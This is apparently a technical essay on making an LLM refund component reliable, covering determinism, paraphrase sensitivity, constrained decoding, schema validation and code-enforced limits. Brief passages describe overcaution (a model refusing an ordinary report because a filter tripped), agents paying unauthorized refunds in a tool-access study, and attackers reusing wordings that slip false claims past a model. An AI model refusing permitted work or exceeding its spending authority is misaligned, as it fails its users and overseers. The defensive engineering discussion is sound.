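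For an audit, a repeated decision may not be enough. In *DFAH-Bench*, agents built on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 worked through synthetic financial cases three times each. About 95% of the decisions agreed, but only 45% to 52% of runs took the most common path, meaning the same lookups in the same order with the same inputs and results. In one case, because the search was worded differently, two runs found 50 earlier cases and the third found no history, but all three ended in "escalate". To find out what a decision was based on, an auditor needs a log of that particular run. The log must also be complete, and agreement between runs doesn't show that it is. When Khatchadourian deleted the same calls from the records of 48 runs, the measured agreement stayed perfect.

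Equal treatment is the reason customers would care about most. If two people could send X identical valid refund claims, it would treat them differently about 2% of the time. Y would always treat them alike, although it might wrongly refuse both. To get this benefit in practice, the shop has to make more requests identical. Its code could remove names and order numbers and send the model only the facts the policy uses, such as the type of goods and days since delivery, though the customers' own words would still differ.

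Stricter control doesn't have to reduce quality. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that using code to reject badly formed plans before an agent could use any tools made measured reproducibility perfect in all four test conditions and also raised task success. However, the higher task success may come from rejecting bad plans rather than from repeatability.

### The case against requiring it

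A deterministic mode can slow a server severely, and the money spent making up for this might buy more safety if spent on checks instead. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that determinism is also harmful in itself. They think reducing a model's many possible replies to one per prompt hides its uncertainty, removes alternative lines of reasoning and prevents testers from seeing rare dangerous replies. They accept that bit-for-bit determinism is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits, but as general aims they prefer a stable distribution of outputs and a stable meaning.

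Their point about lost alternatives applies when the server always picks the top token, which is only one way to be deterministic. A deterministic server can also run the same claim with seeds 1, 2 and 3 and return three different replies, each repeatable. The shop could take the majority decision, or send the claim to a clerk whenever the three disagree.

Taking the top token can also be more accurate. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), a study of writing out nested expressions and reading them back, reports that the model Phi-4 was right 35.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 13.9% at temperature 1. Even at temperature 0, its most accurate setting, Phi-4 was wrong on nearly two thirds of the expressions.

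The warning that repeatable output can create false confidence is stronger. A tester who sends each claim once at temperature 0 sees one reply and learns nothing about the other replies the model could have given. If the live component also runs at temperature 0, a dangerous reply with a probability of 1% may never appear for that exact message, but a slightly different message could produce it. Choosing a model for its repeatability can also lead a buyer to a weaker one. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent across runs as larger ones.

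Fixed errors also help an attacker who searches for failures. Joshi and colleagues point out that determinism makes a successful attack reliably repeatable. A fraudster who finds one message that gets a false claim past Y can reuse its wording until the shop notices and blocks it. Against X, any false claim has a 1% chance of succeeding, and the shop can defend itself by limiting the number of claims per order.

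Finally, Y repeats its errors when given the same input, so a customer whose phrasing it misreads will get the same denial however often they resend the message.

### How much rewording changes the output

Turning off random sampling does not remove a model's sensitivity to wording. *SPENCE* (2026) tested models that turn questions into database queries and found that accuracy fell as the grammar of the paraphrased questions moved further from the original. In a repeat of the test with two models and four sets of questions, the trend was the same at temperatures 0 and 1. The test was designed to detect whether models had seen the questions in training, so part of the drop may come from losing the advantage of familiar wording. A refund component would not have that advantage with new messages.

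Rabanser and colleagues ran a broader test on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They set the temperature to 0 where possible and otherwise kept the vendor's default. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each task in five ways that imitate real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on 26 airline customer-service tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks. The researchers suggest that the results differ because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that misreads an open question may start a completely different web search. The refund component is closer to the airline case because it has only three possible decisions.

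Their measure can hide changes, however. It divides accuracy after rewording by accuracy before, and caps the result at 1. If an agent gets 20 of 26 tasks right, and rewording breaks three of those and fixes three others, it scores 1 although six customers get a different outcome.

The most reassuring result has the same weakness. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Two other models checked each paraphrase, and the researchers dropped any that either one flagged as changing the meaning. Across 262 matched prompts, they found no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the living creature first. That is good evidence that rewording didn't push the models in one direction, but it doesn't show how many individual choices changed and cancelled out.

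Rewording a prompt can have much larger effects on open-ended tasks. In *AlienBench* (2026), models invented creatures from another planet, and judges scored how far each departed from familiar life. Researchers wrote five new versions of the prompt and collected 10 responses per version from each model, with the settings unchanged. Mistral Large 4, the most sensitive model, averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the new ones. Some of that difference may be chance, given only 10 responses per version, and one version added that the creature had "evolved", which arguably changes the request.

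Evidence on how the layout of data affects output is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields, changed date formats and wrapped replies from tools in an extra layer, and most models handled these changes well. But in *DFAH-Bench*, both banking gates judged 44 real situations from the assistant's work in four layouts, three times each. After subtracting each gate's ordinary variation between repeats, Khatchadourian found that the typed-choice gate changed its verdict more often than the generative gate, by 8.33 percentage points when only the formatting changed and by 10 points when the identifiers changed as well. These figures are descriptive because some verdicts were missing, but the typed-choice gate was more sensitive to these changes even though it gave more consistent verdicts across repeats in the other test.

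### Exact clauses and tolerances for the refund component

The shop should require exact repeatability where somebody really does repeat an input, and set a tolerance where the inputs only resemble each other:

| Duty | Clause |
|---|---|
| A resent request gets the decision already made | Exact: code returns the saved reply |
| Engineers can reproduce faults and compare versions | Exact: a test server with a fixed deployment |
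| The shop can account for an old decision | Exact: a saved record of the input, the reply and the policy |
| Claims get the decision that the policy requires | Tolerance: at most 10 wrong decisions in 500 |
| Equal claims get equal decisions | Tolerance: the wording test below |
| The reason fits the decision | Tolerance: any accurate wording |

The first three rows don't require a deterministic mode for live traffic, so a shop that can't get one from its vendor can still meet the first and third. For the second, it needs a model that it can run itself. The fifth row needs a new clause:

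> Each quarter, staff prepare five versions of each of 200 test claims: the original, a rewording, one with typing errors, one in broken English, and one with the order record's fields rearranged. Two people who have not seen the component's decisions confirm that the facts are the same. The decision and amount must match across all five versions for at least 190 claims. A clerk reviews every mismatch.

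This clause counts claims with any mismatch, so changes in opposite directions can't cancel out. A component that gives mismatched decisions on 10% of all such claims would pass about 1% of the time. A component that denies everything would always pass, so the limit on wrong decisions has to apply as well.

If the component also gives different answers to identical requests, a mismatch between versions may not come from the wording. Staff can run the test on a deterministic server, or send each version several times and compare the variation within versions with the variation between them. They can also learn from the pattern of errors. *Latent Coherence* (2026) asks for the same probability in three wordings to separate noise from persistent mistakes. If the component wrongly denies a claim in all five versions, it has probably misapplied the policy. If it denies only the version in broken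 English, the wording is the more likely cause.

The tolerances should depend on who acts on the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy, because a person who reviews a draft can catch its errors. The shop could accept 20 mismatches while clerks approve every payment, and return to 10 before the component starts paying customers itself. In either case, it should not accept even one £400 refund on a £40 lamp, so it needs to check every reply against that limit instead of setting a tolerance.

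## Constraints on the form of the output

Ordinary code can reject a £400 refund on a £40 lamp only if it can find the amount in the reply. It can't compare "we'd be happy to give you forty pounds back" with a price. The shop's specification therefore needs a clause about the form of the output before code can enforce any rule about the contents.

### Schemas, types and grammars

A schema lists the fields that data must have and gives each one a type, such as a whole number, text, or one of a fixed set of words. Developers usually write schemas for language models in JSON Schema, which describes data in JSON, a text format in which a record looks like {"decision": "deny", "amount": 0}. A grammar is a set of rules that generates every permitted text and no others. It is more general than a schema and can describe a whole programming language.

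An ordinary program called a validator can decide whether any finished text satisfies a schema, so nobody has to judge what counts as damage or as a pedestrian. But as Stoica and colleagues observe, structured outputs typically specify syntax and very little of the meaning.

### Blocking the tokens that would break the schema

The shop could ask for JSON in the prompt, but that would only make valid replies more likely. Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break the schema. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the usual loop, which runs as follows:

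1. Software called an engine compiles the schema into an automaton or a grammar. An automaton is a map of states that records how far the text has got and what may come next. Data with unlimited nesting needs a grammar, because the engine must remember how many brackets are still open.
2. The engine updates its position and finds every token that could still lead to a valid text.
3. The model scores all tokens as usual.
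4. The engine sets the probability of the other tokens to zero and renormalises, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they again add up to 100%.
5. The software chooses one of the remaining tokens and repeats the process from step 2. It permits the end marker only when the text is complete.

Suppose the refund component is about to write its decision, and the model assigns a probability of 60% to "approve", 20% to "refund", 15% to "deny" and 5% to "escalate". The schema does not list "refund", so the engine blocks it. Dividing the other three probabilities by their total, 0.8, gives 75% for "approve", about 19% for "deny" and about 6% for "escalate".

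The reply is guaranteed to satisfy the schema if the engine blocks everything the schema rules out and generation reaches the end marker. This holds at any temperature and for any prompt, including one that contains an attacker's message, though the attacker can still influence which valid reply appears.

The shop caps replies at 300 tokens, so generation may stop before the end marker and leave a reply without its closing bracket. Blocking can cause this. Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a confused model can keep printing valid text without closing the record until it reaches the token limit. A model may also refuse to answer. The libraries described in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* handle refusals separately, so the shop's code has to expect replies that contain no decision.

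In *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), the share of valid replies from six open-weight models rose from 55.7% to 92.2% with blocking switched on, which left 7.8% invalid. Replies cut off at the length limit may account for some of these.

### How much of a schema the engines enforce

The other condition, that the engine enforces the whole schema, often fails too. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software, and tested six engines on most of the collection. Each engine had 40 seconds to compile a schema and 40 more to produce one reply. The table shows the share of schemas that three of the engines accepted, followed by the share for which the reply was valid:

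| Schemas | No blocking | Guidance | XGrammar | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% valid | 98%, 96% | 100%, 93% | 89%, 89% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% valid | 90%, 86% | 91%, 79% | 30%, 29% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% valid | 60%, 41% | 69%, 28% | 9%, 9% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI ran its own, stronger model and the others used a small Llama model. Still, OpenAI's engine took a different approach, rejecting most complicated schemas but nearly always producing valid output for those it accepted. The open-source engines accepted many more schemas and failed more often, sometimes because they ran out of time. OpenAI's approach suits the shop better, since the shop's engineers will notice a rejected schema before launch.

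OpenAI reported 100% compliance on its own test of complex schemas, compared with under 40% for an older model. This is consistent with the 9% in the table if OpenAI tested only schemas that its engine supports.

An engine can also accept a schema but enforce only part of it without warning, which Geng and colleagues call under-constraining. They tested four open-source engines on an official test suite with 45 categories of schema features. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid text in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. However, Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar.

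These results date from January 2025, and engines have changed since, but the problem persists. *DConstrain* (2026) describes an engine for diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. The engine failed on 13.7% of the benchmark's schemas because they used features it didn't support, and on another 4.8% because it exceeded memory or time limits. *DConstrain* also reports 124 schemas for which XGrammar accepted a complete text that violated the schema.

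Blocking does not have to slow a component down. In Geng and colleagues' tests on function calls, generation took 6.4 milliseconds per token with Guidance and 15.4 without blocking. When the schema allows only one continuation, such as a field's name, Guidance inserts it without running the model. Two other engines took about 30 milliseconds per token, and one of them, Outlines, also took 3.5 seconds to compile a typical schema.

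### Valid replies in the wrong proportions

An engine permits a token if any valid text can follow it, however unlikely that text is. This can badly distort the output.

Suppose the shop adds a field for the type of claim, with four permitted values: "damaged item", "missing parcel", "unused return" and "customer fraud". A customer returns a lamp because he has changed his mind. The model gives "customer" a 90% probability as the first token, because it would usually write "customer changed mind", which isn't on the list. It would follow "customer" with "fraud" only 1% of the time. It gives "unused" a 10% probability as the first token, and would follow it with "return" 90% of the time.

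| First token | Its probability | Valid continuations | Probability of a valid value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "customer" | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| "unused" | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Among the valid values the model would write without constraints, "customer fraud" makes up 0.9 / 9.9, or about 9%. With step-by-step blocking, the engine permits both first tokens, the software picks "customer" 90% of the time, and only "fraud" can follow. The component therefore wrongly labels an honest customer's case "customer fraud" 90% of the time, and every time at temperature 0.

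In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed the effect in a real model. They prompted Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends with a 1, and about 90% of its outputs were correct. They then imposed a grammar that permits only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Whenever the model began with 0, it had to write four more zeros, and the share of strings ending with a 1 fell to 30%.

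In the shop, renaming the value "suspected fraud" would solve the problem. No permitted value would then begin with "customer", so the engine would block that token at the start. Designers can check four values for this problem by hand, but not the grammar of a database language.

### Grammar-aligned decoding and its cost

Park and colleagues propose a different target, which they call grammar-aligned decoding. Valid texts should keep the relative probabilities that the model gives them. If P(w) is the model's probability for a text w, the target is

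Q(w) = P(w) / Σ P(w′), over all valid texts w′

for a valid w, and 0 for any other. To reach this target one token at a time, the software has to multiply each token's probability by c, the chance that the model would go on to finish a valid text. For "customer" that gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and for "unused" 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. After renormalising, the probabilities are 9% and 91%, as they should be.

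Calculating c exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is infeasible for a language model. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it by repeated sampling. Its first reply is the same as with ordinary blocking. It then works backwards through that reply, lowers its estimate of c wherever the engine blocked likely tokens, and samples again. The estimates eventually converge on the true values, but on some problems the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples. The estimates also depend on the prompt, so the shop would have to start again with every customer's message.

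ASAp is slow even with far fewer samples. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 16.6 seconds per reply for ASAp on 14 small grammars, against 3.0 for ordinary blocking. With a full grammar for database queries, a single reply took about 84 minutes. The paper's own system, SHIM, estimates c in advance. For each grammar, it collects 1,000 unconstrained replies and trains a small model to predict, from the position in the grammar and the next token, whether a reply will end up valid. On the small grammars, SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as ordinary blocking and brought the output four to five times closer to the target, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. But on one of four database queries, ordinary blocking was closer.

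Getting closer to the target does not always improve the answers. In Park and colleagues' tests, ASAp produced correct programs 38% more often than ordinary blocking on one family of problems and 73% less often on another.

Suppose, for example, that the refund component's model gives "approve" a 90% probability for a valid claim, but 99% of those replies write the amount as "£40" where the schema requires a bare number. It gives "deny" a 10% probability, and 90% of its denials are well formed. As before, grammar-aligned decoding would choose "deny" 91% of the time, even though the claim is valid. Ordinary blocking would approve the claim 90% of the time and force the amount into digits. Alignment helps when the invalid text means something different from the valid text, but does harm when the model has only used the wrong notation.

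### Whether a fixed format makes answers worse

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) started a long dispute by reporting that strict formats can reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks, although they can improve it on classification. According to Geng and colleagues, Will Kurt replied the same year that poor prompts and schemas had caused the decline. Geng and colleagues used Kurt's prompts to test an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three reasoning tasks, and all four constraint engines did at least as well as unconstrained generation. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 80.1% without constraints to between 81.6% and 83.8% with them.

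Lee and colleagues separately measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it on six open-weight models. Requesting a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points. Schema descriptions and examples in the prompt did not eliminate the loss. Letting the model answer freely and then converting the answer in a second call improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gain from drafting freely before constraining the output. On school mathematics, the share of a one-billion-parameter model's replies that were both valid and correct rose from 15.24% to 39.0%.

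The loss may already be disappearing from commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing when Lee and colleagues requested a format. Blocking still caused one large loss, a 59-point fall in GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics when an engine forced it to write XML, another data format. The model filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Its accuracy with JSON did not fall, which suggests that a vendor may have trained its model for one format only.

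Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that blocking cannot reduce the probability of a correct answer under certain conditions. The prompt and any reasoning before the answer must stay the same, and the schema must permit the correct answer Y. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t on the way to Y. Then

P(Y with blocking) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

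Each Z is at most 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged.

The example of the customer who changed his mind shows how little this may help. Blocking raises the correct value, "unused return", from 9% to 10%, consistent with the theorem, but it also raises "customer fraud" from 0.9% to 90%. Without blocking, about 90% of the values would have been invalid and a validator would have caught them all, whereas with blocking the same share is valid but wrong.

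In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from narrower constraints, which specified something about the answer, such as that it was a whole number from 0 to 999. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports a similar result. On 100 tasks, enforcing the specific schema worked better than enforcing JSON in general, which worked better than no blocking.

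Nguyen and colleagues found that blocking helped, while Lee and colleagues found a small loss, partly because the two groups scored replies differently. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer inside a malformed reply, but Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if software couldn't extract it. Nguyen and colleagues' method is closer to the shop's situation, because the shop's payment software can't read malformed replies either. The proof also holds the reasoning fixed, whereas in Lee and colleagues' single-call tests the model had to reason inside the required format.

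### Blocking tokens or trying again

The shop could instead let the model write freely, validate the finished reply, and retry if it fails. This is rejection sampling, and Park and colleagues note that it yields exactly the distribution that grammar-aligned decoding aims for. For the customer who changed his mind, 91% of the accepted values would be "unused return". But only 9.9% of attempts would be valid, so the shop would need about ten on average. After three attempts, it would still have no valid reply in 73% of cases. Those cases would go to a clerk, which is slow but better than falsely accusing a customer.

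Most tasks are easier than this. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of being valid, three attempts will all fail in one case in 1,000 on average. But a deterministic component would give the same invalid reply to the same request, so the shop would have to change the request before each retry, for instance by adding the validator's error message.

| | Blocking tokens | Validating and retrying |
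|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | Every finished reply is valid, if the engine enforces the whole schema | Every accepted reply is valid, if the validator is correct |
| When it returns nothing usable | The engine rejects the schema, the model refuses, or the reply hits the length limit | Every permitted attempt fails |
| How it can distort decisions | It can force a reply that the model would rarely have written | It favours decisions that the model happens to format well |

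The two methods work well together. A validator checks a short reply very quickly and catches cut-off replies and gaps in the engine's coverage.

### An output schema for the refund component

The shop drops the field for the type of claim and writes this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reason": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 200},
    "decision": {"enum": ["approve", "deny", "escalate"]},
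    "amount_pence": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 50000}
  },
  "required": ["reason", "decision", "amount_pence"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

It adds a clause about enforcement:

The engine blocks every token that would break the schema, and a separate validator checks the finished reply. If the reply is incomplete, invalid or a refusal, the claim goes to a clerk and the component pays nothing.

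The reason comes first so that the model can write some reasoning before it commits to a decision, if the engine follows this order. The reason's limit of 200 characters should keep replies in plain English below the cap of 300 tokens, provided the engine also limits the whitespace between fields, which JSON doesn't. The model can choose "escalate" when a claim is unclear. Without that option, the engine would force it to approve or deny the claim.

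The maximum amount is £500, the price of the shop's most expensive product. The shop could generate a new schema for each order and set the maximum for the lamp at 4,000 pence, but this might hide errors. If the model began to write 40000 one digit at a time, the engine would block the last zero, and the shop would never learn that the model had been about to refund £400. Geng and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case, in which an engine blocks the comma in "89,000" and the model writes "890000".

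The schema also permits a denial with a refund of £40. JSON Schema can exclude this with the keyword "oneOf", which lists alternative forms for a record. But *DConstrain* records 178 rejections connected with that keyword, so the shop enforces the rule in ordinary code.

Now the customer with the cracked lampshade writes in, and the component replies:

```json
{
  "reason": "You returned the lamp unused, so we are refunding it in full.",
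  "decision": "approve",
  "amount_pence": 40000
}
```

The customer still has the lamp, which cost £40. The policy doesn't cover partial refunds, so the claim should have gone to a clerk. The validator reports no error because the reason is short enough, "approve" is on the list, and 40000 is a whole number between 0 and 50000.

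## Constraints on the meaning and effects of the output

The schema permits a £400 refund on a £40 lamp because it describes only the form of a reply. To prevent the payment, the shop needs a rule about what the reply means or what it can cause. How well that rule protects the shop depends heavily on where the shop puts it.

### Three strengths of the same rule

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts constraints by how strongly a program enforces them. A prompt-only constraint is an instruction in the prompt, and nothing checks whether the model followed it. With a code-checked constraint, the program tests each reply and rejects or repairs any that breaks the rule. A capability-bound constraint removes the model's ability to break the rule, for example by never giving it access to a particular tool.

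The shop can write its limit on refunds in all three forms:

| Strength | The rule in the refund component | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The prompt says "Never refund more than the customer paid." | A mistake by the model, or a customer's message that talks it out of the rule |
| Code-checked | Code compares the amount in the reply with the price in the order record and sends any larger refund to a clerk | A bug in the comparison, or a path through the program that skips it |
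| Capability-bound | The payment service accepts an order number but no amount, and pays the recorded price less any earlier refund | Nothing the model writes, only a mistake in setting up the payment service |

The third form is possible because the policy doesn't cover partial refunds, so the order determines the amount. It also handles a case that the second form misses. If a customer claims twice for the same lamp, each reply may specify £40 and pass the comparison, and the shop pays £80. A check on single replies can't limit the total, but the payment service can because it processes every payment.

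Weng and colleagues write that a capability-bound constraint "does not fail at all". Nothing the model writes can make it fail, but people can set up the boundary incorrectly. Anthropic relied on such a boundary in its hacking exercises, but the machines turned out to have internet access. The shop should therefore test the payment service too, for instance by sending it a £400 request and confirming that it rejects it.

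Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a refund limit on six models, with ten runs each. A customer demanded an immediate refund of $1,200, and the right response was to pay nothing and escalate. When the models could call the refund tool directly, they paid a refund in 54 of 60 runs. This is weak evidence about written rules, because the models were guided only by hints in the tools' descriptions.

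When software outside the model enforced a $500 limit, no refund exceeded it. But in nine runs the model paid $500 when the customer had not agreed to accept that instead of a larger refund. The limit reduced the cost of a wrong decision but did not correct it. Only one run clearly tried to exceed the limit, so the design gives more reason to trust it than the experiment does. The researchers work for the company that sells the system, and they tested a simulation of it.

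### How reliably models follow written instructions

The prompt is the best place for some rules. For example, comparing two numbers can't determine whether the policy settles a claim, so the shop has to ask the model to escalate claims the policy doesn't settle.

Models have become much better at following long lists of simple instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, a 2025 paper, tested 20 models on writing a business report that included up to 500 given words. With all 500, the best model included 68% of them. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that newer models included all 500 in a May 2026 rerun. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of the words with lists of up to 5,000.

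Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems. Including a given word is one of the easiest instructions to follow, yet a reply that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits 50. The shop needs each reply to follow every rule, which is a much harder standard to meet.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured it directly. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid, an exact number of paragraphs and a fixed closing sentence. Code checked every rule. The table shows the share of essays that obeyed all of them:

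| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

The collapse occurred whether the rules were written as a bulleted list, plain text, prose or a table. Moving them from the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, to the user's message helped two models and hurt two others. Eliav's paper has not been peer reviewed, and none of the five models was a vendor's flagship.

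Part of the decline comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model obeys each of n rules with probability p, and failures are independent, it obeys all of them with probability pⁿ. At 99% per rule, that gives 90% for 10 rules and 45% for 80. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), Vasileva tested 14 models on 1 to 12 constraints and found that failures were close to independent. Beyond five or six constraints, the models no longer reliably met all of them at once.

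Eliav's figures fall faster than multiplication alone would predict. Sonnet 5's 94% for 10 rules implies about 99.4% for each, which would give 60% for 80 rules if nothing else changed, but the observed figure was zero. Either each rule must become less reliable as more are added, or the rules must interfere with each other, since an essay of limited length has room for only so many required words.

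Results on realistic instructions are also mixed. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research, describes AgentIF, a benchmark built from the instructions of real agent applications. Even the best model fully complied with fewer than 30% of the instructions. On AdvancedIF, a set of dialogues written by experts, GPT-5 met every requirement in about 78% of the dialogues. Both benchmarks date from 2025, so current models may well do better. The review also covers an experiment by Mittal in which models had to solve another task at the same time. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, but compliance with requirements about the end of the answer fell by up to 50%. "Never refund more than the customer paid" is a prohibition, so it may be among the more durable instructions.

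These results don't suggest that a prompt can replace a check that code can perform. The shop should still keep the refund limit in its prompt so that fewer replies fail the check and need a clerk.

### Contract layers around a model call

A contract layer is code that wraps a model call and tests what goes in and what comes out. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, adapts the idea from Design by Contract, the practice of writing preconditions and postconditions into a program so that it checks them as it runs. The layer works as follows:

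1. It checks that the input has the right types.
2. It tests the programmer's preconditions. If one fails, it can ask a model to repair the input.
3. It calls the model to produce an output.
4. It tests the output's types and postconditions.
5. If a test fails, it adds the error message to a new prompt and tries again, up to a set number of times. It keeps the earlier errors in the prompt so that the model doesn't repeat them.
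6. If no attempt passes, the component returns either a safe default or its raw, unverified output.

As with the schema validator, the guarantee covers only replies that pass, and it depends on the quality of the tests. Any given reply passes only with some probability, which Leoveanu-Condrei estimates by running the component N times and counting the runs in which every test passes. The paper describes the design but reports no benchmark results, so it doesn't show how often replies would pass in practice.

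A repaired output can pass the checks and still be wrong. In step 2, a model may fill in a missing field with a value that has the right type but is false, such as an order number the customer never gave. The same can happen in step 5. Suppose the layer reports that £400 exceeds the price of the lamp, and the model changes the amount to £40 but still approves the claim. The output now passes, even though the approval rests on the false assumption that the customer returned the lamp. The shop should therefore treat an excessive amount as a sign that something has gone wrong and send the claim straight to a clerk.

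Repair is safer when the error message determines the right answer. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), an agent tries to refund $989.70 to a customer's Mastercard, although the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Code drops only that action and returns the reason to the model. The model explains the policy, the customer accepts a refund to the gift card they originally paid with, and the second attempt succeeds.

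Such checks take very little time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a median of 0.72 milliseconds per check, measured from the agent's side, with 32 agents running at once. On customer-service tasks, enforcing the policy in software improved compliance without reducing task success in the runs where agents had tried to break it. Those agents also had the policy in their prompts, so the comparison shows the effect of adding enforcement to prompt instructions.

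Writing the checks takes more work. *Think Before You Act* (2026) has a model translate a customer-service policy into Python code that lists the violations in each proposed change to a database. The model then reviews logged actions that the code flagged and corrects any misreadings of the policy in the code. Engineers can read the finished code before using it. The code applies the same rules every time, including any misreading the engineers overlook.

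### What programs actually check

To study how well existing software does this, Weng and colleagues examined 496 call sites (places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply) in 40 popular open-source agentic systems, such as coding assistants and research tools. At these sites, 48% of the models' outputs could determine what the program did next or could run as code, and no person saw 73% of those outputs.

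Reading code reveals the checks it contains, but a missing check leaves no trace. The researchers therefore needed a list of the checks each call site ought to have, drawn up without sight of the code. They divided the job among four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol and each with access to different material:

1. The first read the call site in its surroundings and described what the call had to achieve, leaving out the existing prompt, schema and checks.
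2. The second saw only that description. It listed the ways the call could fail and derived an expected contract. It kept a constraint only if a realistic failure could occur without it, if it rejected no legitimate output, and if the other constraints didn't already imply it.
3. The third saw only the code and extracted the constraints that the program really imposed.
4. The fourth compared the two lists.

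Three of the paper's authors made 17,428 judgments of the agents' work. Two labelled each item independently, and the third settled 604 disagreements. The reviewers could not see the code while reviewing the descriptions and expected contracts. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Cohen's kappa, a more familiar measure, was only 0.33 for whether a description was free of implementation details. Kappa can be low when nearly every item gets the same label, as happened here, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

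The main results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Call sites with code checks both before and after the call | 82% |
| Call sites that meet their whole expected contract | 5.3% |
| Expected constraints not fully met | 63% |
| Expected postconditions not fully met | 72% |
| Existing constraints in prompts that the program only requests | 67% |

The first two rows are compatible because programs mostly check whether they can read a reply, and less often whether it makes sense, such as whether the model chose one of the tools on offer. The shop's schema validator counts as a check after the call by the first measure, even though it accepted the £400 refund.

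The 5.3% figure makes performance look worse than it is, because most expected contracts contain several constraints, with a median of four for each job that a call site performs. If a program met each constraint 37% of the time, independently, it would meet all four only about 2% of the time. The 63% figure is therefore more informative, though it includes many partial successes. For 39% of expected constraints, the program checked the right property but missed some values or paths through the code.

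The programs studied did not protect consequential calls noticeably better than others. Where the output could steer the program or run as code, 61% of expected constraints were unmet, compared with 66% elsewhere. Where the expected contract called for a capability limit, only 25% of the programs' constraints were that strong, and another 40% relied on a code check. Many checks that developers left to the prompt would have been easy to code, including 268 rules about form, such as a maximum list length.

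An unmet constraint isn't necessarily dangerous. Weng and colleagues judged that 83% of the gaps posed no realistic security threat, often because they arose before the model had replied or because a later check stopped the bad value. In runtime tests of 60 weaknesses they judged exploitable, they triggered 38. Small code changes stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and completely closed 23 of the weaknesses.

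The expected contracts also reflect a judgement about what programs should check, and other analysts might write different ones. The first agent had to read the code, so details of the code could have reached the second agent. But excluding the 48 descriptions that reviewers flagged for this changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. The study covers one version of each program and no commercial closed-source products. Its runtime tests mostly used a single model, so they don't show how often the same failures would occur with the models each program normally uses.

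### Why "safe" resists a coded check

A program can check a refund against the limit by comparing two numbers, but it can't check "Replies shall be safe" that way. Stoica and colleagues suggest specifying rules for safe health advice and checking answers against them, though someone still has to decide whether a given sentence breaks the rules. The grounding problem described earlier for "pedestrian" also applies to "harmful".

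Suppose a customer asks whether she can keep using the lamp with its cracked shade, and the component writes "Yes, it will be fine." That answer is harmless if the crack is only cosmetic, but it could kill her if the crack exposes a wire. A list of forbidden words won't catch the answer, because none of its words is suspicious, and the list would also block good replies, such as "Do not touch the exposed wire." Arize ran into a similar problem in its test when Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to write the business report, apparently because a combination of ordinary words on the list had triggered a safety filter.

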